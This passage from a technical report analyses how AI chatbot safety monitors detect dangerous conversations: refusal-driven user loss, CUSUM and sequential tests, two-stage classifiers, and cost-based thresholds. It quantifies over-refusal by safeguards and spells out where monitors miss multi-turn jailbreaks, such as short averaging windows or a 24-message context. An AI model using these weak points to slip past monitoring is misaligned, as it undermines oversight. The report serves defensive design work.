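| GPT-4.1 mini | Risky messages | −0.2 points | −0.7 to +0.3 |
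| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Risky messages | +8.2 points | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In the seven samples with a clear effect, refusals drove away between a quarter and a half of the users who would otherwise have continued. These losses look smaller as a share of all users because many would have stopped after the first reply anyway.

For Koala, an older open model, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev adjusted for the content of their requests. People who send risky requests tend to have short conversations whether or not the chatbot refuses. A company that compared refused users with everyone else without this adjustment could therefore blame its monitor for many departures the monitor didn't cause.

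The effect may be smaller with current chatbots. The estimates fall across the three GPT-4 releases, although their confidence intervals overlap. Longer refusals may also keep more people talking. In the November 2023 sample, the drop was 16.6 points after short refusals and 9.6 points after long ones.

Kireyev measured only what users did after the first reply. A novelist interrupted at turn 80 has a draft in the conversation and so more reason to stay, but may already have put up with several false alarms. Some of the refused requests were harmful, and a company may be glad when the users who made them give up. But people who stay only to argue or retry count as continuing, so the figures probably understate how much a refusal reduces the number of satisfied users.

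Abandoning a conversation is also much less serious than abandoning a product. In the largest sample, 93% of conversations came from IP addresses that appeared more than once, so some of the people who left a conversation may have opened a new one and tried again.

### Leaving the product

Reports that safety interventions drive customers away are common but hard to interpret. In September 2026 Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. Perla hears from customers directly, but people who use a routing service probably already want alternatives to any single model, and his company benefits when they do. He did not say how many had switched.

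Market shares and app ratings can't establish how users respond to a monitor's interventions, because companies rarely change a monitor without changing other things at the same time. When Anthropic reduced interventions in Fable 5.1, it also released a more capable model and cut the price of rereading stored text by 75%. If customers had come back that month, any of these changes could have been the reason.

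In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to model how refusal policies affect chatbots' market shares. Votes are good evidence of which answer people prefer, but a model based on them could exaggerate how readily people switch chatbots, because switching, unlike voting, may mean giving up saved conversations and a subscription.

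Simply comparing cancellation rates between users who got false alarms and those who didn't could mislead even a company with complete records. Heavy users get more false alarms because they send more messages, and they are also the least likely to cancel, so false alarms might appear to reduce cancellations.

An experiment could avoid this problem by randomly deciding which users see false alarms. Kireyev points out that testing a looser refusal policy normally means answering risky requests, but a company could limit the test to alarms that a slower, more careful check has found to be false. Half the users would get the usual interruption each time, and the other half would get a normal answer. The company would compare how many in each group were still active three months later, how many had cancelled, and how many said they had moved to another chatbot. Both groups would have the same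 model at the same price, so any difference beyond chance would come from the false alarms.

The experiment would need about 25,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in three-month retention from 80% to 79% due to false alarms. That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, but a small company might not have that many.

An easier option is to compare users whose harmless messages scored just above the monitor's threshold with users whose harmless messages scored just below it. The two groups should be very similar, except that only the first was interrupted. This needs only existing records, but it measures the effect of borderline false alarms, not the most baffling ones.

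Crisis messages need a different experimental design, because withholding one from someone who may be suicidal is hard to defend. A company could instead vary the wording, or how soon the message reappears, and measure how many people contact a helpline and how many keep talking about what is wrong.

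## Judging the whole conversation and checking alarms twice

Raising the monitor's threshold on every turn is the simplest way to reduce false alarms, but a threshold strict enough for 50 turns makes the example monitor (d′ = 3) miss most single dangerous turns. A monitor can avoid some of these misses by using more information, either by combining evidence from several turns or by running a second check before it acts on an alarm.

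### One alarming turn or many suspicious ones

A monitor with a per-turn threshold flags a conversation based on its highest-scoring turn. It could instead add up the scores. Suppose danger raises the score on each of k turns by d′ standard deviations, and the monitor's errors on those turns are independent. The total then rises by an average of kd′ single-turn standard deviations, but its own standard deviation grows only by a factor of √k, because chance highs and lows partly cancel. The d′ of the total is therefore √k times the d′ of one turn, so it doubles with four turns and triples with nine.

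The benefit disappears when the danger is brief. If only one of n turns is dangerous, the others add noise and no signal, and the d′ of the total falls to d′/√n. The next table compares the two methods on 50-turn conversations, with each threshold set so that 1% of harmless conversations raise an alarm:

| Where the danger appears | Caught by the worst turn | Caught by the total |
|---|---|---|
| One turn, 3 standard deviations above average | 29% | 3% |
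| Ten turns, 1 standard deviation each | 5% | 18% |
| All 50 turns, half a standard deviation each | 6% | 89% |

A conversation in which someone mentions a suicide plan only once resembles the first row, while one in which someone extracts weapon instructions through dozens of innocent-looking questions is closer to the last.

Adding scores also makes false alarms much more likely for harmless users who always look slightly risky. Over 50 turns, the crime novelist whose ordinary turns score one standard deviation above average has about a 24% chance of a false alarm if the monitor uses only the worst turn's score. If it uses the total, a false alarm is almost certain, because the same small excess is added 50 times.

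The √k rule also requires errors to be independent across turns. If turn scores within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, ten turns multiply d′ by 1.6 instead of 3.2, and no number of turns can multiply it by more than about 1.8.

Averaging the message scores fails to account for persistence. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out that if every message in an attack scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after four messages or forty, so a threshold of 0.7 never catches it. Corll instead takes the highest score and adds 0.45 times the share of messages that look suspicious, plus bonuses for signs such as several kinds of suspicious phrase. Under this method, the attack scores 0.95, while a chat with one weak match in four messages scores 0.41.

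On 10,654 conversations, this formula caught 90.8% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless chats, often because of role-play. Corll assembled almost all the attacks from suspicious phrases in an existing collection, which suits a monitor that searches for such phrases. The formula caught no attacks in two other collections, where the attackers used innocuous language.

Averaging works better over a short stretch of text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe, a simple classifier that reads Claude's internal activity as Claude writes. During training, the probe averages its scores over 16 tokens, so one odd token can't get a harmless reply flagged. In use, it keeps a running average that gives older tokens steadily less weight. With false alarms held at 0.1% of a sample of ordinary chats, this smoothing let fewer known attacks through.

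Sixteen tokens are about a dozen words, and harmful instructions usually run much longer. Averaging is riskier over long prompts. Google DeepMind researchers report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that the MultiMax probe design classified long prompts more accurately than probes that average across the text. A conversation has no natural window length, since a dangerous passage can last one turn or fifty.

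### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to inspect a batch of goods one item at a time and stop as soon as the evidence was clear. Applied to a conversation, the test has three steps:

1. For each turn, calculate the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the turn's score would be in a dangerous conversation than in a harmless one.
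2. Add the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. For the bell curves used here, it equals d′x − d′²/2, where x is the turn's score in standard deviations above the harmless average.
3. Raise an alarm if the total reaches an upper limit, declare the conversation harmless if it reaches a lower one, and otherwise read the next turn.

The tolerable error rates determine the limits. For 1% false alarms and 10% misses, they are about ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.5 and ln(0.10/0.99) = −2.3.

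If each dangerous turn is only mildly suspicious (d′ = 1), dangerous turns add 0.5 to the total on average and harmless turns subtract 0.5. The test then needs eight or nine turns on average to decide about a dangerous conversation, while a test with the same error rates that always reads a fixed number of turns needs 13.

Wald assumed that a batch is good or bad from the start, but a conversation can become dangerous at turn 41. By then, the test would normally have ended and classified the conversation as harmless. Removing the lower limit doesn't solve the problem, because 40 harmless turns would bring the total to about −20, and it would then take about 49 dangerous turns to raise it to 4.5.

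### Page's CUSUM

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method for spotting when a process changes. His rule, called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), never lets the total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log likelihood ratio of turn t)

The total S starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches a limit h. Here is a ten-turn example with h = 4 and d′ = 1, so that the log likelihood ratio is the score minus 0.5:

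| Turn | Score | Log likelihood ratio | CUSUM | Total without resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | +1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | +0.9 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| 7 | 1.9 | +1.4 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 1.7 | +1.2 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.6 | +1.1 | 4.9 (alarm) | 2.9 |

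The effect of the high score at turn 3 fades because the next two turns are ordinary. From turn 6 the scores stay high, and CUSUM passes 4 at turn 10, although no single score reaches the example monitor's threshold of 2.33. The total without resets is only 2.9 by then.

CUSUM also gives an estimate of where the trouble began. A standard rule takes the last reset as the start. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this rule to locate hostile text within a prompt. Here the last reset is at turn 5, so a reviewer could begin reading at turn 6.

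With h = 4, this CUSUM detects danger after about eight turns on average and raises a false alarm about once in every 340 harmless turns, or in roughly 11% of harmless 50-turn conversations. Raising h to about 6.5 lowers that share to 1%, but detection then takes about 13 turns. If a 50-turn conversation becomes mildly dangerous for its last ten turns, this stricter version catches it roughly 40% of the time. Adding up the scores of all 50 turns catches it 18% of the time, and using only the worst turn's score catches it 5% of the time.

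To catch both brief and prolonged danger, a designer can run CUSUM alongside a strict per-turn threshold and give each half of the 1% budget. The per-turn check then catches 24% of single dangerous turns instead of 29%, which seems a small loss for also detecting slow attacks.

The evidence that CUSUM helps real monitors is weaker than the theoretical case for it. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied it in *SafeDream* to risk scores from an open model's internal activity. In their main test, the full system caught 88.7% of attacks and flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations. Without CUSUM, it caught 93.8% of attacks, and caught them earlier, but flagged 13.8% of harmless conversations. Both versions have a d′ of about 2.6, so CUSUM seems to have had the same effect as a higher threshold. The conversations averaged only about five turns, which gave CUSUM little time to accumulate evidence.

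### A false alarm limit for any length

On harmless data, CUSUM will eventually cross any limit, because it starts over after every reset. Repeated checking also causes false alarms in other tests. *Who Drifted* (2026) examined tests for detecting changes in a stream of AI-graded answers. One common test had a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, but when it was rerun after every observation, it raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A method called an e-process raised a false alarm on 3%.

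An e-process works like a series of bets that a conversation is dangerous, made by a gambler who starts with $1. Each turn multiplies the gambler's money by the likelihood ratio. If the conversation is harmless, the bets are fair, so the gambler's money averages $1 over many such conversations.

Suppose the gambler stops on reaching $100, and this happens in a share p of harmless conversations. Those conversations alone contribute 100p dollars to the average. The average can't exceed $1, so p is at most 1%. In general, the chance of ever reaching 1/a dollars on harmless data is at most a, however long the conversation is. This result, called Ville's inequality, lets a designer set a false alarm limit for the whole conversation without guessing its length.

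CUSUM has no such guarantee because each reset in effect gives the gambler a new dollar after a loss. But without resets, the gambler can be nearly broke when the danger begins. In the ten-turn example, the gambler ends with about $18, and an alarm requires $100.

One remedy is to divide the dollar into 50 equal parts and start betting a new part at each turn. The guarantee still holds because the average is still $1. But a part that starts when the danger begins must grow 5,000-fold to reach $100 by itself. With d′ = 1, that takes about 17 dangerous turns, compared with about 13 for the CUSUM that limits false alarms to 1% over 50 turns.

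The bets are fair only if the designer knows how harmless scores behave. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) estimates the likelihood ratio by training a separate classifier for each step of a sequence on labelled examples. Because errors in these estimates can break the guarantee, a second version of the method sets its alarm limit from the highest values reached in a separate set of good sequences.

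### One threshold set on whole conversations

A much simpler monitor may do nearly as well. Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions of *E-valuator* with their own method, a single threshold set on whole sequences. One way of setting the threshold keeps the false alarm rate within the target on average over the samples a designer might use. A stricter way keeps the rate within the target for all but a small, chosen share of those samples.

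The first test monitored step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, and an alarm was correct if the final answer was wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 90% of its answers right, and a small Mistral model got 26% right. Both simple thresholds kept false alarms within the target. The first version of *E-valuator* exceeded its 5% and 10% false alarm targets on Mistral's solutions. Its second version and the stricter simple threshold found similar numbers of wrong solutions, but the simple thresholds found them earlier, after about half the steps.

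Schirmer and colleagues then looked for harmful content. All the methods kept false alarms under control, and the simple thresholds again raised alarms sooner. On red-teaming chats, in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, the simple thresholds and *E-valuator*'s second version both used Llama Guard's scores. *E-valuator*'s second version caught the largest share of harmful content, but still less than 80%. On a collection of single exchanges, the simple thresholds caught nearly all of it using scores from a small model trained for that exact task.

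The simple thresholds may be slower than they appear. Schirmer and colleagues averaged each method's delay only over the unsafe sequences it caught, so a method that misses slow, difficult cases will look faster.

The quality of the scores mattered more than the rule for combining them. When the researchers replaced the specialist mathematics checker with Mistral's confidence in its own words, the hit rate at a 30% false alarm rate fell from over 90% to about 50%.

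These guarantees assume that future conversations resemble the labelled ones used to set the threshold. Specifically, whole conversations must be interchangeable, meaning that a new one could swap places with any in the sample without changing the probabilities. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) explain in *Conf-Guard* that this is less restrictive than it sounds, because turns within a conversation can depend on one another in any way.

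Zhang and colleagues use the same approach to limit misses, setting the threshold on malicious conversations so that the monitor ends a chosen share of them before a harmful reply appears. A monitor that blocked every conversation would also meet this guarantee, so the false alarm rate still depends on how well the scores separate malicious conversations from harmless ones.

With false refusals held at 5% of harmless conversations, a harmful reply got through in 3 to 13% of attacks written by an AI. When attacks used prompts from human red-teamers, a harmful reply got through in 20% of them with a normal chatbot and 47% with one set up to comply. A company that tested only on AI-written attacks could badly overestimate its protection.

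Zhang and colleagues also set thresholds on some attack strategies and tested them on others. The guarantee held in most cases but not all. Limits on false alarms are probably more reliable, because attackers have a reason to invent new methods, while harmless users have no reason to provoke the monitor. But harmless traffic also changes when a product adds a language or a feature, and the company then needs a new sample of it.

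### Detectors trained on whole conversations

Rules like CUSUM combine separate scores, but a company can also train a model to judge the conversation directly. For *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the security company Zscaler built a detector in two layers. The first summarises each message separately. The second reads the summaries in order and can look back at individual words. They tested it on 14,038 conversations:

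| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same first layer, but averaging the summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reading only the latest turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The two-layer detector had fewer false alarms and fewer misses than the others, so its advantage can't come from the choice of threshold. The averaging version did much worse, as expected from Corll's argument.

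Jailbreaks made up 41.7% of the test conversations, which is why 95.9% of the detector's alarms were correct. If one conversation in 1,000 were a jailbreak, only about 3% of alarms would be correct at the same error rates. The detector also ran only once per conversation in the test, whereas a live monitor would probably run it after every message.

The detector also reads only the last 24 messages, or about 12 turns, and at most 256 tokens of each. By turn 80, its input no longer includes the opening message in which the novelist explained the plot.

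Some conversation-level detectors score well mostly because of differences in conversation length. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) predicted which of 7,525 attacks on chatbots would succeed from how each conversation's meaning shifted between messages. The area under the ROC curve was 0.991, nearly perfect. But successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran for all eight allowed turns, so the detector was mainly measuring length. When each conversation was cut to six turns, the area fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. A similar mismatch had made Mishra and colleagues' monitor flag every ordinary chat.

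A monitor can also reduce the harm of a false alarm by choosing a milder response. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) describes TrajSafe, a monitor trained to read the conversation and send private instructions to the chatbot. It can let a message pass, have the chatbot ask about the user's purpose, shape the answer, steer towards a safer goal or tell the chatbot to refuse.

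TrajSafe learned through trial and error in simulated conversations when to intervene. Half of its reward depended on how safe the conversation was, and half on how sparingly it intervened. In a harmless conversation, it received all of the second half only if it never intervened, and a single intervention reduced that half by at least 70%. In a malicious conversation, it received all of the second half for one or two interventions and a smaller share for more than two.

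Guo and colleagues tested TrajSafe on 132 malicious and 146 harmless scenarios, with an AI model playing the user. These results are for the small chatbot Llama-3.1-8B:

| Safeguard | Malicious conversations with a harmful reply | Harmless conversations with a refusal | Harmless turns with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 8.9% | – |
| Llama Guard 3, checking prompts | 61.4% | 21.9% | 7.3% |
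| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, checking prompts | 29.6% | 55.5% | 23.2% |
| TrajSafe before trial-and-error training | 40.9% | 15.1% | 22.6% |
| TrajSafe | 9.9% | 11.6% | 5.4% |

TrajSafe added only 2.7 percentage points to the chatbot's own refusal rate, but it still intervened on 5.4% of harmless turns. At that rate, almost every 50-turn conversation would include an intervention. The rate should be lower in ordinary traffic, because the harmless scenarios were chosen to look sensitive.

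Many of those interventions may do little damage. TrajSafe intervened on about 13% of questions from MMLU, the exam benchmark that exposed Fable 5's biology blocks, yet Llama's score fell only from 68.7% to 68.3%. Asking users their purpose also gives honest ones a chance to explain. Real attackers may be better at answering that question than the simulated ones, and Guo and colleagues call for tests with people.

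### A cheap check followed by a better one

In two-stage checking, a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The system refuses only after the second check, so a false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation, but the user still gets an answer. The designer can therefore set a low threshold for the second check and a much higher one for refusal. The first threshold has to be low because the second stage can't catch anything the first misses.

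Cunningham and colleagues built such a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe that reads Claude's internal activity runs first and uses almost no compute. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

They ran the system in the background on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so about 109 of every 110 escalated exchanges would have gone ahead normally. If all the refusals were false alarms and independent of one another, a rate of 0.05% per exchange would still affect 2.5% of 50-turn conversations and 9.5% of 200-turn ones.

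Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers. Their own comparison of four systems suggests a smaller improvement:

| System | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 0.073% | 0.019 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 0.009 | 150 |
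| Two stages, without a probe | 0.036% | 0.009 | 28 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 0.050% | 0.005 | 3.5 |

Having one classifier read the question and answer together roughly halved refusals. Adding a second stage, along with other engineering improvements, cut computation by more than 80% and left refusals almost unchanged. The probe reduced computation much further but slightly increased refusals. It may also have made the system harder to break, but that estimate is based on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts.

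In this case, two-stage checking mainly reduced the compute needed to run an accurate classifier. Google DeepMind's cascade also saved compute by running a full language model less than 10% of the time, when the probe's result was uncertain, and it missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone.

Neither result means that a deployed monitor will rarely interrupt anyone, as the launch of Fable 5 five months later showed.

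### When both checks make the same mistake

Two checks reduce false alarms most when their errors are unrelated. Suppose two monitors each have d′ = 3. The first flags 5% of harmless turns, the second would flag 2%, and the system refuses only if both do. If their errors are independent, it refuses 5% × 2% = 0.1% of harmless turns. The next table shows what happens as the correlation between their scores rises, among harmless turns and among dangerous ones:

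| Correlation between the two scores | Harmless turns refused | Dangerous turns caught | Caught by one monitor with the same false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 76% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 78% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 83% | 83% |

If the two checks make independent errors, the pair catches about as many dangerous turns as the original example monitor and raises a tenth as many false alarms. At a correlation of 0.5, false alarms are six times as common as with independent errors, and most of the advantage over a single monitor is gone. At a correlation of 1, raising the threshold on the first check would do as much as adding the second.

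Two monitors' errors can be more correlated than their combined false alarm rate suggests. Karne's pair, each set to a 1% false alarm rate, flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts when an alarm from either monitor counted, which is close to the rate expected from independent errors. However, this means both monitors flagged about 0.2% of harmless prompts, about 20 times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent. Requiring both to agree would therefore cut false alarms about fivefold, compared with a hundredfold for independent errors.

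Checks that use different kinds of evidence should overlap less. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers. They measured the correlations on attempted jailbreaks, so the result supports better detection but doesn't show how often both checks would flag the same harmless message.

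Running the same check again helps less than running one that reads more of the conversation. The Ash audit's AI judge read each conversation four times, which can filter out random errors but not consistent ones. A second classifier that reads only the novelist's suicide note will probably make the same mistake as the first. One that also reads the opening turn, where the novelist described the plot, is more likely to be right, though a person in danger could also claim to be writing a novel.

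## Choosing a threshold from the costs of both errors

Better evidence reduces both kinds of error but rarely removes them. In a report covering watch lists and airport screening in the United States, Scurich (2022) says the scores of dangerous and harmless people will overlap no matter how accurate the algorithm is. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, and the best one depends on the cost of each kind of error.

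### The cheapest threshold

Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each compared with handling the same conversation correctly. With b for the base rate, a for the false alarm rate and h for the hit rate, the average cost per conversation is:

cost = (1 − b)aF + b(1 − h)M

Lowering the threshold increases the first term and reduces the second. To find the best place to stop, consider only the conversations that get one particular score. Suppose that a share D of dangerous conversations get it, and a share H of harmless ones. Out of N conversations, that makes NbD dangerous ones and N(1 − b)H harmless ones. Flagging them all costs N(1 − b)HF, and letting them all pass costs NbDM. Flagging is cheaper when the second figure is larger, which is the same as:

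D/H > ((1 − b)/b) × (F/M)

D/H is the likelihood ratio used in Wald's test. For two bell curves with the same spread, it rises steadily with the score, so the rule gives a single threshold:

threshold = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − b)/b) × (F/M)]

The next table applies this to a monitor that gives each conversation one score. It assumes that d′ = 3 and that one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous. Costs are multiples of the cost of one false alarm.

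| Cost of a miss | Best threshold | Harmless conversations flagged | Dangerous conversations caught | Precision | Total cost per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 93% | 1.4% | 13,400 |
| 100 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 77% | 6.2% | 3,500 |
| 10 | 3.03 | 0.12% | 49% | 29% | 630 |

The threshold of 2.33 used in earlier examples is close to ideal if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 1,000, the total error cost at that threshold is about twice that of the best one. If a miss is only as bad as ten, the threshold is worse than having no monitor, because it prevents 75 misses, equivalent to 750 false alarms, but raises about 990 false alarms.

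Flagging a conversation is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above F/(F + M), which is 0.1%, 1% and 9% in the three rows. The same rule applies to a person deciding whether to act on an alarm. This cut-off is for a conversation that only just reaches the threshold, and most flagged conversations score higher. Low precision alone therefore doesn't show that a threshold is too low. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, 94% of the alarms from the best available monitor are false.

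A designer can also start with a threshold and calculate the cost ratio it implies. At a threshold of 2.33, the likelihood ratio is about 12, so a company that chooses it is acting as if one miss is as bad as 83 false alarms. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, observes that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to reveal the ratio behind their decisions, or don't know it. An AI company that knows its monitor's error rates and the base rate could quickly calculate its own ratio and ask whether anyone there would defend it.

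### Pricing the two errors

*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives a fuller version of the formula, with a separate value for each of the four outcomes. F is then the difference in value between a correct rejection and a false alarm, so it includes the good answer the user would have got without the alarm. M is the difference in value between a hit and a miss, so it includes only the harm that an alarm would have prevented. If a crisis banner saves one life for every 500 people in danger who see it, M is one five-hundredth of a life.

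False alarms also differ in cost. Suppose that nine in ten cost 1 unit each because the user simply carries on, while the tenth costs 91 because it ruins a day's work. The average cost is then 10 units. If a miss costs 1,000 units, a designer who assumed that every false alarm costs 1 unit would flag 6.7% of harmless conversations. The best rate, based on the average cost, is 1.2%.

Averaging the best thresholds for each kind of false alarm also gives the wrong answer, which in this example is 1.65, well below the correct 2.27. Lynn and colleagues show the same effect with someone deciding whether to cycle to work, when heavy rain is much worse than light rain. If the monitor can identify which users would lose a day's work, separate thresholds for them and for everyone else are better than any single threshold.

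The estimated costs of the two errors need only be roughly right. With d′ = 3, a tenfold error in the cost ratio moves the threshold by 0.77 standard deviations and about doubles the total cost. A tenfold error in the base rate moves it just as far. A company that estimated the base rate by counting alarms, and so overstated it by a factor of 20, would set its threshold one standard deviation too low.

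Choosing a threshold by feel is probably worse than choosing it from the costs of both errors. Lynn and colleagues cite several experiments in which people did not easily adjust their thresholds to the payoffs they were given. Reviewers who decide which alerts to escalate may have the same difficulty.

### What long use changes

So far every false alarm has had the same cost, which is a poor assumption over hundreds of turns. A user may barely notice the first needless crisis message and find the fourth infuriating. Suppose the first costs 1 unit, the second 2 and so on. If a conversation has m false alarms on average, and errors are independent, the total cost averages about m + m²/2. Each additional expected false alarm then adds about 1 + m units. At a false alarm rate of 1% per turn, that is 1.5 units in a 50-turn conversation, 3 in a 200-turn one and 11 in a 1,000-turn one, so the best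 threshold rises with the length of the conversation.

Habituation can cancel this effect. If a user is half as annoyed by the fourth banner but half as likely to call the number in a real crisis, F and M both halve, and the best threshold does not change.

False alarms will make some users leave. If 0.5% of turns raise a false alarm, and one in five false alarms makes the user quit the product, each turn has a 0.1% chance of losing the user. After 200 turns, 1 − 0.999^200 = 18% of users have quit. The one-in-five figure is invented and probably too high, since refusals in real chat logs reduced the chance of the user sending even one more message by at most 17 percentage points where the effect was clear. If one in 50 false alarms makes the user quit, the loss after 200 turns is 2%.

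The losses are also uneven across users. Suppose that a tenth of users get false alarms on 2.75% of their turns and everyone else gets them on 0.25%, so the average is still 0.5%. If one in five false alarms makes the user leave, two-thirds of the first group have left after 200 turns, compared with a tenth of the others.

For some dangers, departures also cause misses. Take a user who will mention a suicide plan once, at a random point in 200 turns, and assume that the monitor can do nothing for them if they have already left. With d′ = 3 and one false alarm in five driving the user away, the results are:

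| False alarm rate per turn | Chance of catching the message if the user is still there | Harmless users gone after 200 turns | Chance of catching the message overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46% | 4% | 45% |
| 0.5% | 66% | 18% | 60% |
| 1% | 75% | 33% | 62% |
| 2% | 83% | 55% | 57% |
| 6.7% | 93% | 93% | 33% |

Even a company that wanted only to catch as many of these messages as possible would stop lowering the threshold at a false alarm rate of about 0.9%. Beyond that point, it would lose more detections from users leaving than it would gain from the extra sensitivity.

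This reasoning applies to suicide monitoring, because someone who is safe today may be in danger next month. It mostly fails for weapons monitoring, because biologists who leave over false alarms were never going to attack anyone, so their leaving doesn't make the monitor miss more attackers. Their departure still counts toward F, the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1 unit by itself and has a 20% chance of losing a customer worth 45, its full cost is 10, which raises the best threshold in the first table from 1.50 to 2.27. But departures hardly matter when employees have to use their company's chatbot, when conversations last three turns, or when users never notice the check.

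When alarms go to people, the best threshold also depends on how those people respond. Suppose the share of alerts that parents respond to matches the share that are correct, as it did for most students in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues. If one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, a monitor with a threshold of 1.50 catches 93% of the dangerous conversations, but parents act on only about 1% of all dangerous conversations. That share peaks at around 18%, with a threshold near 3.5. The monitor then catches only 31% of dangerous conversations, but 57% of its alerts are correct.

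The threshold doesn't need to rise if recipients respond to a fixed share of alerts whatever the precision. If they act on 70% of alerts, for example, the benefit of hits and the harm from mistaken actions both fall by 30%. The threshold also needs little change if alerts are quick to check and recipients have time to check them all, although F then includes that time.

### A threshold for each action

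F and M both depend on which response the alarm triggers, so a company that uses several responses needs several thresholds. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) applies the same idea to a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat without testing, and derives two probabilities that separate the three choices.

Some patients who may have a blood clot in the lungs can't have the definitive scan because they are allergic to its contrast agent. According to National Academies Press' *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology*, many physicians would give such a patient anticoagulant drugs even if the chance of a clot was only 5 to 10%. That threshold implies that they consider a missed clot 9 to 19 times as bad as unnecessary treatment.

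The same reasoning applies to a notice to a parent. Suppose that a needless notice costs 100 units and failing to send a necessary one costs 1,000. Without any way to check, the company should send the notice when the chance of danger is above 9%. Now add a human review that costs 1 unit, confirms 90% of real cases and wrongly confirms 5% of harmless ones. For a conversation with a probability q of danger, the average costs are:

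- do nothing: 1,000q
- review first: 1 + 100q + 5(1 − q)
- notify at once: 100(1 − q)

Doing nothing has the lowest expected cost when the probability of real danger is below 0.7%, and notifying at once does when it is above 48%. Between those two values, the company should review first. If the danger is immediate, waiting for a review can also cause harm, so the cut-off for notifying at once should be lower than 48%.

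Five responses might look like this for the monitor in the first table, with d′ = 3 and 100 dangerous conversations in 100,000. The cost ratios are invented.

| What the alarm triggers | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Chance of danger needed | Harmless conversations affected | Dangerous conversations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A silent second check | 10,000 | 0.01% | 23,200 | 99 |
| A helpline banner | 1,000 | 0.1% | 6,700 | 93 |
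| An answer from a weaker model | 100 | 1% | 1,200 | 77 |
| A notice to a parent | 10 | 9% | 120 | 49 |
| A call to the police | 1 | 50% | 7 | 21 |

Many people will find the last ratio far too low, at least if a call leads only to a short visit. Someone who would accept 499 needless visits for one chance to stop an attacker is using a ratio of 499, and would call once the chance of danger reached 0.2%.

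The table also assumes that the score is the only evidence, which would be reckless for a police referral. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "the first person arrested because an AI called the police", describes an OpenAI referral where outside evidence helped. A former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida had told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI's automated system flagged the chats, reviewers read them, and the company told the FBI. Detectives then compared the chats with text messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. The text messages and guilty plea make this alarm much easier than most to judge correct.

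Account bans may prevent less harm than they seem to. According to O'Leary, after OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, the attacker used a second one, which the company discovered only when the attacker's name became public. If dangerous users can easily return, failing to ban them adds less harm than it appears to, and a company should weigh that smaller harm against the harm to people it bans by mistake.

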